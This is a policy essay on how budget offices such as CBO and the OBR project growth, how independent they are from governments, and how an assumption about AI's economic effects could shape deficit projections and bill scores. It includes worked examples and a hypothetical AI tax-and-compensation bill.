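An error of half a percentage point in projected annual growth is ordinary. According to *Hubris in Scorekeeping*, on the economics blog libertylensecon, CBO projected in 2018 that growth would average 2.0 percent a year through 2024, and it averaged 2.5 percent despite the pandemic. One episode is weak evidence of the typical error, but CBO itself allows for a wider range of outcomes. It sees about a two-thirds chance that nominal GDP growth, which includes inflation, will average between 2.7 and 5.1 percent a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. That range is 24 times as wide as the AI adjustment, though some of it reflects uncertainty about inflation.

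An extra 0.1 percentage points of annual growth raises GDP, and therefore revenue, by about 0.5 percent after five years. CBO's average error in projecting revenue five years ahead is 9.9 percent, about twenty times as much. If CBO had tripled its AI adjustment in February, nobody could tell from total revenue in 2031 whether the change was right. The adjustment still matters for the budget because CBO estimates that each 0.1 points of annual growth is worth roughly $300 billion over ten years.

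### When an inaccurate projection is still useful

A projection can be wrong by a wide margin and still support the conclusion people draw from it. CBO projects that debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 120 percent in 2036. CBO's average error on debt five years ahead is 7.1 percent of GDP. Even if the error were twice that after ten years, debt would still rise under current law, so a legislator can rely on the projected direction without relying on the exact figure.

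The effect of AI in the same baseline does not pass this test. The $300 billion is about 0.7 percent of GDP in 2036, and an economy that is 1 percent larger lowers a debt ratio of 120 percent by a further 1.2 points. Together, these effects reduce projected debt by about 2 percent of GDP, which is much less than the usual error, so Congress should not plan to spend that money. The larger AI effects that economists have modeled, such as a 39-point reduction in debt over thirty years, would matter for policy, but no office has a record of projecting anything like them.

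The direction of past errors matters as much as their size. If an office's errors are large but fall evenly on both sides, a legislature can hold a reserve and expect to be roughly right over time. But the Trustees after 2000 and the OBR after 2010 were wrong in the same direction for a decade or more, and a reserve based on the average error would have run out. AI projections are especially prone to this because they would rely on historical trends, and if AI breaks from those trends, it will probably do so for many years in a row.

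Regular evaluation could shorten such a run, though it would not prevent one. The law already requires the OBR to assess its forecasts at least once a year, and the OBR considers its analysis of risks at least as important for policymakers as its central forecast. CBO publishes the code it uses to evaluate its budget projections, so outsiders can repeat the evaluation. For Social Security, Kashin and colleagues recommended that every Trustees' report review all earlier forecasts and explain what the actuaries had learned from the mistakes.

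For an AI series, the office would also need to evaluate the inputs separately, because total GDP and revenue would reveal little about them. Each year it could check the latest data against its assumptions about how many firms use AI, how fast output per worker grows in the industries that use AI most, and how wages change in those industries. If adoption or wages fell outside the published range in the same direction two years in a row, the office could be required to change the assumption or explain in writing why it had not.

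## Whether the projectors could stay independent

A budget office can lower an AI estimate that the government likes, or admit that an old one was wrong, only if the government cannot easily punish it. Governments have reason to prefer high estimates, because faster projected growth makes tax cuts and new spending look affordable. The law protects some of the bodies that might publish an AI projection much better than others.

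### What makes an office independent

An office's independence depends first on who appoints its head and who can remove them. It also depends on whether the people whose plans it assesses can cut its budget or withhold data. The office should control its topics and publication dates, because a government that cannot change a figure may still delay it. Publishing its methods also helps, since outsiders can then check whether a figure changed because of new evidence.

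| | CBO | OBR | BLS | Social Security actuaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head | Leaders of the House and Senate | Chancellor, with the consent of a committee of MPs | President, with the Senate's consent | Commissioner of Social Security |
| Who can remove the head | Either chamber of Congress | Chancellor, with the committee's consent | President | Commissioner, only for cause |
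| Budget | Annual vote of Congress | Treasury, usually for several years | Annual vote of Congress | Part of the agency's budget |
| Data | Right to federal agencies' data | Right to government information | Own surveys and employers' records | Agency's earnings and benefit records |
| Topics | Requests from committees come first | Own choice, but only current government policy | Own choice within its budget | Mostly set in law |
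| Final say on assumptions | Director | Three-member committee | Commissioner | Trustees |

All four publish their methods, although Kashin and colleagues criticized Social Security's actuaries for giving outsiders too little detail to replicate the forecasts. Social Security's chief actuary has a secure job, but the trustees, most of whom hold government posts, choose the assumptions. The actuary's main safeguard against bad assumptions is a signed opinion in each report on whether they are reasonable.

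CBO's independence rests more on custom than on law. The U.S. Code's *§ 601. Establishment* requires congressional leaders to choose a director without regard to party, but it lets either chamber remove the director by resolution. The House and Senate budget committees informally take turns recommending a candidate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Budget Office*. Leaders from both parties reappointed the current director, Phillip Swagel, according to the House Budget Committee's *Phillip Swagel Reappointed as Director of Congressional Budget Office* (2023). His term ends on January 3, 2027, though he can stay until Congress appoints a successor. CBO's next economic forecast, due soon after that, will include updated views on AI, as Ma (2026) reported in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*.

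Members of Congress also influence what CBO studies. In September 2026, at the request of Senator Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee, CBO calculated how interest rates one percentage point above its baseline would affect debt. Debt would reach 222 percent of GDP in 2056 instead of 175 percent, according to the Senate Budget Committee's *CBO Issues Scary As Hell New Debt Projections That Will Profoundly Impact* (2026). A member could request an AI scenario in the same way. Such requests make it hard for a majority to keep CBO from studying AI, but they also let politicians choose which scenarios CBO publishes. Publishing a fixed set of scenarios every year would reduce their influence.

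### Why governments' own forecasts run high

*Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel 2011), the best-known evidence, compared official forecasts in 33 countries with what happened. On average, governments overestimated their budget balances by 0.2 percent of GDP one year ahead, 0.8 percent two years ahead and 1.5 percent three years ahead (charted in de Rugy, *Excessive Optimism in Official Budget Forecasts*). For the United States today, 1.5 percent of GDP would be nearly $500 billion a year.

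The bias was worse during booms, because a government that expects a boom to last sees no need to save. An AI projection made during a boom would have the same problem, over a much longer horizon than the three years Frankel studied.

Strict deficit limits did not prevent biased forecasts. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* found that most euro countries that broke the EU's limit of 3 percent of GDP kept forecasting, until the crisis of 2010, that they would soon be back under it. A government could meet the rule on paper by raising its growth forecast, which is easier than raising taxes. If a budget rule depended on the official assumption about AI, finance ministers would have the same temptation to make it optimistic.

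Since 2000, Chile has had panels of outside experts, rather than its finance ministry, estimate the long-run trends behind its budget, including the price of copper, its main export. Frankel found that Chile's forecasts were not too optimistic even in booms, and that the country ran surpluses from 2002 to 2007. One country with strong copper revenue is limited evidence, but later research supports the same conclusion. In *The Rise of Independent Fiscal Institutions* (2018), Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues found that countries with fiscal councils had more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts. Some of that difference may arise because governments that want honest forecasts are more willing to create a council.

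The advantage of independence looks smaller in the United States, where the administration's revenue projections have been only slightly less accurate than CBO's. That comparison does not show which projections were more optimistic.

### The White House's 3 percent

The Trump administration expects the economy to grow 3.0 percent a year through 2036, while CBO expects 1.8 percent. After ten years, the economy would be about 12 percent larger under the administration's forecast than under CBO's. CBO estimates that each 0.1 percentage point of annual growth changes deficits by about $300 billion over ten years, so the gap between the forecasts would be worth roughly $3.6 trillion, or 15 percent of the deficits CBO projects.

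Nearly all of the growth projected in the White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* comes from productivity, with output per hour rising 2.9 percent a year, compared with 2.1 percent from 1953 to 2019. The White House credits deregulation, tax policy and AI, but gives no separate figure for any of them. If AI explained the whole 0.8-point increase, its effect would be eight times CBO's estimate and equal to the top of the OBR's range. The administration probably attributes less than that to AI, since it lists AI after its own policies, but outsiders cannot check this without a published figure.

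Some of the gap between the two forecasts is legitimate, because an administration normally assumes that Congress will adopt its proposals, whereas CBO assumes current law. But the White House also expects the interest rate on ten-year government bonds to fall from 4.3 percent in 2025 to 3.3 percent by 2030, even though CBO expects faster productivity growth to push rates up. The rate was 5.2 percent on September 24, 2026, according to the Senate Budget Committee. The White House had forecast an average of 3.7 percent for 2026, and CBO had forecast 4.1 percent. Both forecasts were below that day's rate, partly because of the war with Iran, but the White House's was further off.

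The two sides also disagree about what 3 percent growth would achieve. "With 3% growth, we grow our way out of this," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September. In October, Swagel gave a rough estimate that stabilizing the debt would take real growth of 5 to 6 percent a year. When debt is about 100 percent of GDP, the calculation is simple:

growth needed = interest rate + primary deficit as a share of GDP

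With an interest rate of 4.5 percent and a primary deficit of about 2.5 percent, growth would have to be 7 percent including inflation, or about 5 percent without it. This calculation assumes a fixed primary deficit, but faster growth would gradually shrink it. That may be why the Penn Wharton Budget Model, which Ma also cites, has a lower estimate of 3.5 to 4 percent. Even that is faster than the White House expects.

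### How governments have put pressure on projectors

In 2003, the Bush administration was promoting a drug benefit for Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. CBO estimated that the bill would cost about $395 billion over ten years. Richard Foster, the chief actuary at the agency that runs Medicare, expected $500 billion to $600 billion, and the head of the agency threatened to fire him if he gave Congress his estimates. The threat worked, even though it would have been hard to carry out because the law allowed Foster to be fired only for cause. The House passed the final bill by five votes, and the administration disclosed an estimate of $534 billion only after the president had signed it.

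Hungary's government went further. The country had set up a fiscal council with a professional staff in 2009. After the council criticized the new government's plans in 2010, parliament ended its funding and replaced it with a three-member body without a comparable staff. The new council later gained a veto over budgets but had little capacity to produce its own projections.

Kevin Page became Canada's first parliamentary budget officer in 2008. The government could dismiss him without cause, and for a time his office received about a third less funding than it had expected. Departments later refused to give him details of planned spending cuts, and when he went to court to get them, the court dismissed his case in 2013 on procedural grounds. Since Parliament strengthened the office in 2017, budget officers have served seven-year terms, and the government can remove them only for cause and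 with Parliament's agreement.

On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak hiring in July and lowered its job estimates for May and June by 258,000. President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, alleging without offering evidence that the figures were manipulated (AP's *Trump fires Bureau of Labor Statistics commissioner after dismal employment report* (2025)). The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at a Crossroads* (2025) objected that McEntarfer was midway through a fixed four-year term. But the term lasts four years "unless sooner removed" (U.S. Code, *§ 3. Commissioner; appointment and tenure of office; compensation*), which gives a commissioner little protection.

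Nothing suggests that anyone has altered BLS figures since then. In August 2026, the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a career BLS economist, as commissioner, hours after the bureau had again published large downward revisions. The bureau's capacity is a greater concern. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, reports that more than a third of senior posts were vacant at the start of the year, and that the administration plans to remove job protections from about 50,000 federal employees. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, fears that statisticians will be among them. Without experienced staff, the BLS could not produce a good AI projection even if nobody interfered.

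A federal regulation protects the bureau's methods. It requires departments to let their statistical agencies decide how to produce and publish statistics, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation* (2025). Inspectors general will begin checking compliance on or after December 10, 2026. The regulation was already in force when McEntarfer lost her job, and the White House budget office, which wrote it, could also propose to weaken it.

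CBO has faced a threat to its independence, but Congress has not acted on it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Removing the Director of the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), a one-sentence resolution from January, gives no reason for the removal. It was referred to the Budget Committee, and Swagel was still director in October. A bill from the same day, listed in the index of the Congressional Record, would rename the office the "China Budget Office". A single member can introduce such measures, so they are weak evidence of what a majority wants.

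One bill would ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to count the jobs lost to AI. The GAO also works for Congress, but the president nominates its head. In November 2026, Trump nominated a deputy director of the White House budget office for the fifteen-year post (Rosenberg, 2026, *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role*). Legislators creating an AI series would therefore have to consider how Congress and the president choose the head of the office that produces it.

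Richard Hughes resigned as chair of the OBR in December 2025 after poor security in its publishing system accidentally made its November forecast available online before the Chancellor had presented the budget. His resignation differs from the earlier cases, but it is still relevant to AI because a projection of AI companies' profits could move share prices, and anyone who saw it early could trade on it.

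### Data from companies with a stake in the result

Since 2024, federal law has required agencies to give CBO any data its director considers necessary, with or without a written agreement, as long as CBO keeps confidential material private. The requirement does not cover private companies. CBO could probably request company records that the Labor Department obtains under its new agreements with AI firms, but a firm could keep the records on its own computers and give the department only summaries, or stop sharing data after a projection it disliked.

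Selective sharing can distort a result even if the data are accurate. Suppose ten companies with 10,000 workers each adopt AI. Six keep all their staff and four cut 1,000 jobs each, so employment falls by 4 percent. If only the first six share their records, the data show no job losses.

Congress could require large companies to answer a confidential survey, as it already does for the economic census. Federal law lets statistical agencies use such answers only for statistics, which should reassure companies that regulators will not see them. Until Congress does so, the office could publish the names of the companies that supply data and the share of employment they cover. It could also rerun the projection without company data to show readers how much the result depends on that data.

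### Governments that have promised an AI boom

When Britain's government launched its AI plan in January 2025, it cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise productivity growth by up to 1.5 percentage points a year. Ten months later, even the highest estimate in the OBR's range was about half as large. The OBR could contradict the government because it makes the official forecast. An AI series run by the Labor Department would be less independent, since the administration that expects 3 percent growth could appoint and dismiss the people in charge.

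A panel like Chile's could set the AI assumption instead. Suppose seven experts estimate that AI will add 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 3 points to annual productivity growth. The plain average is 0.66. Chile drops the highest and lowest answers, and here that would give:

(0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.6) ÷ 5 = 0.32 points

One enthusiast would therefore have much less influence. A government could still fill the panel with enthusiasts, so the opposition should nominate some of the members. The finance ministry could use a different figure in its own budget, provided it published that figure and explained the difference.

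### Staff who come from AI companies

A budget office would need people who understand how AI systems work and how fast they are improving, and many of those people work for AI companies. CBO can hire outside experts for up to a year at a time. Someone on such a contract might expect to return to an AI developer and might hesitate to project large job losses, or might be too confident in a product they helped build. Even academic specialists often have ties to the industry. The scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, for example, came from Anthropic's research institute. No AI company is known to have influenced a budget office's projections, but no office has yet published an AI projection large enough to give a company much reason to try.

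The office could require staff on the project to disclose their financial interests and sell any shares in AI companies. It could also bar them from joining an AI company for a year after they leave. A longer ban would offer more protection but would discourage the few qualified applicants, who could already earn far more elsewhere. A reasonable compromise is to have industry experts advise on what AI can do while permanent staff choose the economic assumptions.

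### Biases of the projectors' own

Critics of official forecasters argue that independence from politicians can mean that nobody holds them to account. Mark Calabria, the US chief statistician, made the general point after McEntarfer's dismissal: "Everything in government is embedded in politics and is embedded in accountability" (Nextgov's *Federal statistical system needs help to meet its 'basic mission'* (2025)). McEntarfer has called the dismissal an attack on the bureau's independence. Elected officials have good reason to set an office's duties and question its methods, but if they fire its head over an unwelcome number, the public may distrust later figures even when they are right.

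Republicans on the House Budget Committee have focused on CBO's methods. At a November 2025 hearing, members pressed Swagel about the office's models, transparency and accuracy, and about the benefits of an independent audit, according to the committee's *Top Moments* (2025). Some of the criticism follows disputes over particular scores, but the concern about bias is reasonable. Even without political pressure, the OBR was too optimistic about productivity for most of its first decade.

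Independent offices may lean toward caution when they project AI's effects. If CBO adds 1 point for AI and the boom never comes, it will take the blame alone, whereas if it adds 0.1 points and misses a boom, most other forecasters will probably have missed it too. Elmendorf thinks CBO's figure should be higher, which is consistent with such a bias, although CBO may have weighed the evidence differently.

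An audit could look for such a bias in the way an office revises its AI assumption. If the office uses all the evidence it has, its next revision should be about as likely to go up as down. The chance that five revisions in a row would go in the same direction is then:

2 × (½)⁵ = 1/16, or about 6 percent

A run like that would justify asking the office why it kept making small revisions, though it would not prove bias. Swagel has said that growth will be stronger in the forecast due in early 2027, so CBO's first revision to its AI boost may well be upward. To keep the audit from becoming another source of pressure, both parties could choose the auditors, who could examine past revisions without recommending a number for the next forecast.

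## Whether official numbers discipline policy or distort it

Independent budget offices seem to make government forecasts more accurate, but there is little good evidence that they make governments borrow less. Their estimates also affect how legislators write bills, and some laws have turned out worse because legislators wanted a more favorable estimate. An AI projection could likewise improve forecasts and make some laws worse.

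### More accurate forecasts, but not clearly smaller deficits

Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, studied 27 EU countries, some of which had a fiscal council (the usual European name for an independent fiscal institution). They compared each country's record with and without a council and adjusted for shocks that hit every country in the same year. With a council, the average error in forecasts of the budget balance before interest was smaller by about 1 percent of GDP, and countries did better against their own limits on deficits and spending by about the same amount. Both estimates are imprecise, and the councils may not have caused all of the improvement.

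The study found no clear effect on growth forecasts, which is where an AI assumption would enter. Private forecasters already publish alternatives to the government's growth forecast, so a finance ministry has less room to exaggerate growth than its own budget balance. *Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026) found more favorable results in 55 European and Latin American countries. These countries created their institutions in different years, so the paper could compare those that already had one with those that did not yet. Errors in growth forecasts fell within two years, and errors in revenue and spending forecasts fell after four to five. This is better evidence of cause and effect, although a country may reform other parts of its budget process at the same time.

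More accurate forecasts do not necessarily lead to smaller deficits. Marcano, Sánchez and Puente (2024), in *¿Los consejos fiscales inciden en la gestión de las finanzas públicas nacionales?*, compared each country that adopted a fiscal council with a weighted mix of countries without one whose finances had previously followed a similar path. They treated the difference that appeared after adoption as the council's effect. Some estimates were favorable, but most showed no significant effect on deficits or debt. A sample of a few dozen countries may be too small to reveal a moderate effect.

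The number of fiscal councils more than doubled between 2010 and 2024, to 54, but many governments still break their own fiscal rules. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 60 percent of advanced economies exceeded their debt limits in 2009–2019, and about 20 percent exceeded their deficit limits. More than two-thirds of countries with fiscal rules changed at least one between 2020 and 2024, often by loosening the target. Councils may have little influence where the government only has to explain why it disagrees with them, as in Britain.

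Beetsma and colleagues also found that governments with stronger fiscal rules published more optimistic budget forecasts, as euro countries did under the EU's deficit limit. Outside forecasters do not always correct this optimism. Merola and Pérez (2013), in *Fiscal forecast errors*, found that international agencies' deficit forecasts for 15 European countries had some of the same problems as the governments' own. The agencies' staff relied on governments for information and may have absorbed their political bias.

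### Social Security in 1983 and since

Social Security provides the best American example of a long-range projection that led to reform. In 1982, the Trustees warned that the retirement fund would be unable to pay benefits on time starting in July 1983. A bipartisan commission led by Alan Greenspan set out to close the seventy-five-year shortfall projected by the actuaries, 1.8 percent of taxable payroll. Its proposals covered about two-thirds of the shortfall, and Congress covered the rest mainly by raising the retirement age from 65 to 67. The increase began with people born in 1938, who were about 45 when the law passed and had two decades to adjust.

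The projection probably influenced the size of the reform more than the decision to pass one. Congress acted because benefit checks would otherwise have been late within months. Without the seventy-five-year estimate, Congress might have raised just enough money to get through the decade.

Later warnings have had much less effect. In 1996, the Trustees projected that the combined reserves would run out in 2029, and thirty years later they project 2034. The warning has been roughly right, but Congress has not passed a comparable reform. In January 2025, Congress raised benefits for some retired public employees, although CBO had estimated that this would cost $196 billion over ten years and exhaust the fund about six months sooner.

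Budget rules make the warning easier to ignore. CBO expects the retirement fund to run out in 2032, after which benefits would have to fall by an average of 28 percent, according to *CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget. But the law requires CBO to assume in its baseline that Social Security keeps paying full benefits. CBO told members of Congress that this assumption added $1.4 trillion to projected spending through 2035 in its January 2025 baseline. A bill that let the Treasury borrow to pay full benefits would therefore be scored as costing nothing, even though current law does not allow that spending.

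### Clinton's health plan

President Bill Clinton's 1993 health plan would have required most employers and households to buy insurance through regional health alliances. The administration left the premiums out of the federal budget and said the plan would reduce deficits by nearly $60 billion over six years. In February 1994, CBO concluded that the premiums were government receipts because federal law would compel people to pay them. It also estimated that the plan would increase deficits by about $70 billion over the same period.

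Opponents used CBO's report as proof that the plan was a large tax increase. CBO's estimate that the plan would reduce the country's total health spending by about 7 percent by 2004 received much less attention. The bill never reached a floor vote in either chamber. Insurers and many businesses were campaigning against it and Democrats were divided, so it might have failed regardless of CBO's estimates.

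Legislators took account of the precedent when they wrote the Affordable Care Act. They considered requiring insurers to spend at least 90 percent of premiums on medical care. In December 2009, CBO warned that this requirement, combined with the bill's other rules, would make private insurance essentially a government program for budget purposes. The final law set the minimum at 80 or 85 percent, depending on the type of plan. There were other arguments for a lower minimum, such as small insurers' higher costs, but CBO's accounting rule gave Congress a reason unrelated to patients to avoid 90 percent.

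### The long-term care program that saved money on paper

The Affordable Care Act also created CLASS, a voluntary insurance program for people who need help with daily activities such as bathing and dressing. Participants had to pay premiums for at least five years before they could claim benefits. The ten-year budget window therefore included many years of premiums but few of benefits, and CBO estimated that CLASS would reduce deficits by $70 billion. That was about half of the $143 billion in total savings that helped supporters pass the law.

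CBO said at the time that the program would eventually add to deficits. Medicare's chief actuary also warned that most enrollees would be people who expected to need care, which would push premiums up and drive healthier people away. The $70 billion figure was accurate for what would happen within ten years, but it was a poor guide to whether the program could work.

A longer projection stopped CLASS before it began. Senator Judd Gregg had added a requirement that premiums keep the program solvent for seventy-five years. In October 2011, the health department announced it could not find a way to meet that test, and Congress repealed CLASS in January 2013. The seventy-five-year estimate had more influence than most long-range projections because the government could not legally start the program unless the estimate showed it would stay solvent.

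### Tax cuts that would pay for themselves

Supporters of tax cuts have long argued that conventional scores overstate the cost because they ignore economic growth. In 2017, the Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that the Republican tax bill would cost $1.46 trillion over ten years before any effect on the economy. Its dynamic score added two effects, $451 billion in revenue from growth and $66 billion in extra interest:

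1,456 − 451 + 66 = $1,071 billion

Growth would recover about a quarter of the cost. The Treasury instead assumed growth of 2.9 percent a year under the president's whole economic program and projected $1.8 trillion in extra revenue, more than enough to cover the cost. Congress passed the bill without treating either estimate as a limit.

Later corporate tax receipts did not settle the argument. They fell from $297 billion in 2017 to $205 billion in 2018, then eventually reached record levels. But by then inflation and pandemic spending had raised profits, so total receipts cannot show how much growth the tax cuts caused.

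Economic feedback seems to have raised the estimated cost of the 2025 reconciliation act. The conventional score was $3.4 trillion. Interest on the extra debt brought the total to $4.1 trillion, according to American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill*. CRFB reports that the total reached $4.7 trillion when CBO also included changes in growth and interest rates, though that estimate covers a period ending a year later.

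A rough calculation shows how economic feedback can make a tax cut more expensive. CBO expects the act to make the economy 0.7 percent larger in 2034 and to raise interest rates by 0.1 to 0.2 points in most years. With GDP of about $43 trillion and revenue at 17.8 percent of GDP, the larger economy would produce about $54 billion in extra tax. An extra 0.15 points of interest on $47 trillion of debt would cost about $70 billion a year once the Treasury had refinanced that debt. A dynamic score that counted only the growth would likewise understate the cost of an AI bill.

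### A new baseline for the 2025 tax act

In 2017, Congress set most of the tax cuts for individuals to expire after 2025, which kept the bill within its ten-year deficit limit and avoided raising later deficits. As the expiry date approached, Republicans wanted to make the cuts permanent. This was very expensive measured against current law, under which taxes would rise in 2026. The chairman of the Senate Budget Committee instead used a "current policy" baseline, which assumed the cuts would continue, so extending them counted as costing nothing.

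| Question about the Senate bill's tax title | Current-law baseline | Senate's adjusted baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on deficits, 2025–2034 | Nearly $3.5 trillion higher | $0.3 trillion lower |
| More than $1.5 trillion added to deficits? | Yes | No |
| Higher deficits after 2034? | Yes | No |

CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025), a letter to Senator Merkley, contains both sets of answers. The last row was especially important because Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget bills with a simple majority. During reconciliation, a senator can object to provisions that increase deficits after the budget window, and overruling the objection takes 60 votes. The new baseline removed that obstacle without changing how much tax the government would collect.

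Its supporters had a reasonable complaint that budget rules treat spending and tax cuts inconsistently. CBO must assume that most large spending programs continue after they expire, and in January 2025 this added $1.8 trillion to projected spending over ten years, including $1.1 trillion for food aid. Extending those programs is therefore scored as having no cost, and Republicans could ask why extending a tax cut should be scored differently.

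But Congress had used the expiry date to hold down the cost in 2017 and then ignored it in 2025, so most of the cost of the later years never counted against a limit. The final score also measured some changes against current law and others against current policy, according to Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Senate-Passed Reconciliation Bill Budget, Economic, and Distributional Effects* (2025). Depending on the baseline, the enacted law either adds $3.4 trillion to deficits or reduces them by $366 billion, according to Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits*.

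Congress could use the same method again to make ten of the act's temporary provisions permanent. Doing so would cost another $858 billion, but it would score as free when measured against current policy.

### Budgets written to Britain's headroom

In Britain, the main criticism is that chancellors write budgets to fit the OBR's estimate of fiscal headroom, the margin by which the government expects to meet its rules. In October 2024, Chancellor Rachel Reeves had £9.9 billion of headroom against a target for 2029–30. By March 2025, higher interest costs and weaker growth had turned this into a shortfall of £4.1 billion. Reeves announced enough savings to restore the headroom to £9.9 billion.

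Some of the savings came from disability and sickness benefits. When the OBR estimated that the first package would save less than ministers had said, the Treasury added further cuts within days. Labour members of Parliament rebelled, and by July the government had abandoned most of the savings. The cuts may have had other justifications, but their final size depended on a forecast for four years ahead. The OBR typically revises borrowing forecasts that far ahead by £21 billion, about twice the headroom Reeves was trying to restore.

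The rules also encourage governments to announce tax increases they may never carry out. Britain's official forecasts assumed that fuel duty would rise with inflation, because that was stated policy, but chancellors froze or cut it every year from 2011 to 2025. Each forecast therefore included revenue from an increase that the next budget cancelled.

In November 2025, Reeves raised the headroom to about £22 billion and said the OBR would assess compliance with the rules only once a year. Both changes make small revisions less likely to force sudden cuts. The OBR's estimates still help limit borrowing, because without them Reeves could have ignored the shortfall. The estimates work better when the government leaves enough room for ordinary forecast errors.

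### Spending an AI gain before it arrives

Britain's fiscal rules would make it easy to spend an expected AI gain. The OBR estimates that each extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth lowers borrowing in 2030–31 by about £10 billion. If the OBR raised its AI boost from 0.2 to 0.3 points, the chancellor would gain as much headroom as Reeves had in March 2025 and could use it for a tax cut in the same budget. If the AI gain then failed to appear, the government would have to make up the shortfall later.

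American rules offer more protection because a score measures how a bill changes the budget relative to the baseline. If CBO assumed more growth from AI, projected deficits would fall, but the difference would not pay for a new program. Congress could still use the lower deficits to justify a looser budget target, and a sponsor could ask for a dynamic score that credits a bill with speeding up AI. Either could add to borrowing if the growth never came. Luck has the same concern about the recent productivity pickup.

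### Costs that show and benefits that do not

Help for displaced workers could look worse in a score than it is. Suppose the government spends $6,000 to retrain a worker, who then earns $2,000 a year more and pays an extra $500 in federal tax. A conventional score would show the $6,000 and leave out the extra tax. A ten-year dynamic score would include nine years of it and still show a loss:

9 × 500 − 6,000 = −$1,500

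After twenty years, the government would have collected $9,500, more than it spent. A score would also leave out most of what matters to the worker, such as keeping a home or avoiding years of poor health. Budget offices have good reason to be cautious about such benefits, because sponsors often promise more than training programs achieve. But if an office leaves out all these benefits, cutting worker support will almost always appear to save money.

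The opposite problem would affect a safety rule that slowed AI. Suppose a testing requirement delays the economic gains from AI by one year, and CBO expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points to annual growth. The economy would be about 0.1 percent smaller than the baseline throughout the decade. Federal revenue will average about $7 trillion a year, so the government would lose about $7 billion a year, or $70 billion over ten years. If the baseline assumed that AI added 0.5 points a year, the same rule would appear to cost $350 billion.

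Suppose the testing also removes a 1 percent annual chance of a cyberattack that would cost the government $500 billion. That protection is worth about $5 billion a year, or $50 billion over the decade. If the baseline contains no such attack, a dynamic score would include the rule's $70 billion cost but omit the $50 billion benefit. With both included, the rule would have a net cost to the government of $20 billion, before counting any harm an attack would do to the public.

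CBO already estimates some effects of this kind. For its analysis of the 2025 act, it estimated how immigration enforcement would change the number of science and engineering workers, and used that estimate in its economic models (CBO 2026). A budget office could treat AI regulation similarly, but it would need to model the reduction in risk as carefully as the delay in growth.

### What a single number hides

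The same CBO paper shows how much uncertainty a central estimate can hide. CBO estimates the short-term effect of extra spending by multiplying the initial increase in demand by a number, called the multiplier, that allows for effects on the rest of the economy. Over the first four quarters, $100 billion of extra demand raises output by $38 billion with the low multiplier, $115 billion with the central one and $190 billion with the high one. The high estimate is five times the low one, even though economists have studied government spending for decades.

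An AI score would depend on several numbers with less evidence behind them. Suppose the cost of a benefit is the number of workers AI displaces, multiplied by the average number of weeks they stay unemployed and the average weekly payment. If each of these three numbers could be anywhere from half to twice its central estimate, the total could be anywhere from one-eighth to eight times its own. The extremes would be unlikely if the three errors were independent, but the errors would probably be related, because heavy displacement would also make it harder to find another job.

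### One bill, two AI baselines

A hypothetical bill would tax sales of AI services at 3 percent and pay $10,000 to each worker who loses a job to AI. The two baselines below differ only in how quickly companies adopt AI.

| | Slow-adoption baseline | Rapid-adoption baseline |
|---|---|---|
| AI sales per year | $400 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Workers who qualify per year | 500,000 | 4 million |
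| Tax revenue over ten years | $120 billion | $300 billion |
| Payments over ten years | $50 billion | $400 billion |
| Official score | Deficit falls by $70 billion | Deficit rises by $100 billion |

Under the slow-adoption baseline, Congress could use the $70 billion to pay for a tax cut, and the official score for the bill and the tax cut together would be zero. If companies then adopted AI rapidly, the bill would add $100 billion to deficits and the tax cut another $70 billion, so the government would borrow $170 billion more than the official score had projected.

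The choice of baseline would also affect how legislators wrote the bill. Suppose an amendment limits payments to 1 million workers a year. In the slow-adoption baseline, only 500,000 qualify, so the limit is scored as saving nothing and legislators have no budgetary reason to debate it. In the rapid-adoption baseline, the limit saves $300 billion and leaves 3 million workers a year without help.

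Sponsors who faced the rapid-adoption baseline could copy the timing of CLASS by starting the tax immediately and the payments in year six. Payments within the budget window would then fall to $200 billion, and the bill would appear to reduce deficits by $100 billion. Workers displaced in the first five years would receive nothing, and the bill would add $10 billion a year to deficits after the window closed.

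Publishing both scores would reveal these problems. It would also let legislators ask how likely rapid adoption has to be before the bill loses money on average. If *p* is its probability, the bill breaks even when:

70 × (1 − *p*) = 100 × *p*

That gives *p* = 41 percent. Legislators who think rapid adoption is much less likely than that can reasonably expect the bill to pay for itself, but they should still plan for the possibility that it won't.

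### Publishing a range

CBO sometimes gives a range for a single bill. In January 2026, it told Representative Buddy Carter that it expected to provide a range of estimated effects for a proposal on Medicare drug prices. It could do the same for AI bills by publishing each bill's estimated effects under a slow and a rapid baseline. Congress would still lack the single number it needs for budget enforcement.

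A fixed convention could turn two estimates into one number. When an administration formally proposes a regulation, CBO typically includes half of its estimated effect in the baseline, because the regulation may change or never take effect. If CBO gave equal weight to both AI baselines, the invented bill would increase deficits by $15 billion:

0.5 × (−70) + 0.5 × 100 = $15 billion

Giving each scenario equal weight would produce a poor estimate if rapid adoption were very unlikely. But readers can challenge a stated weight more easily than an unstated assumption that rapid adoption has no chance.

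### Looking beyond ten years

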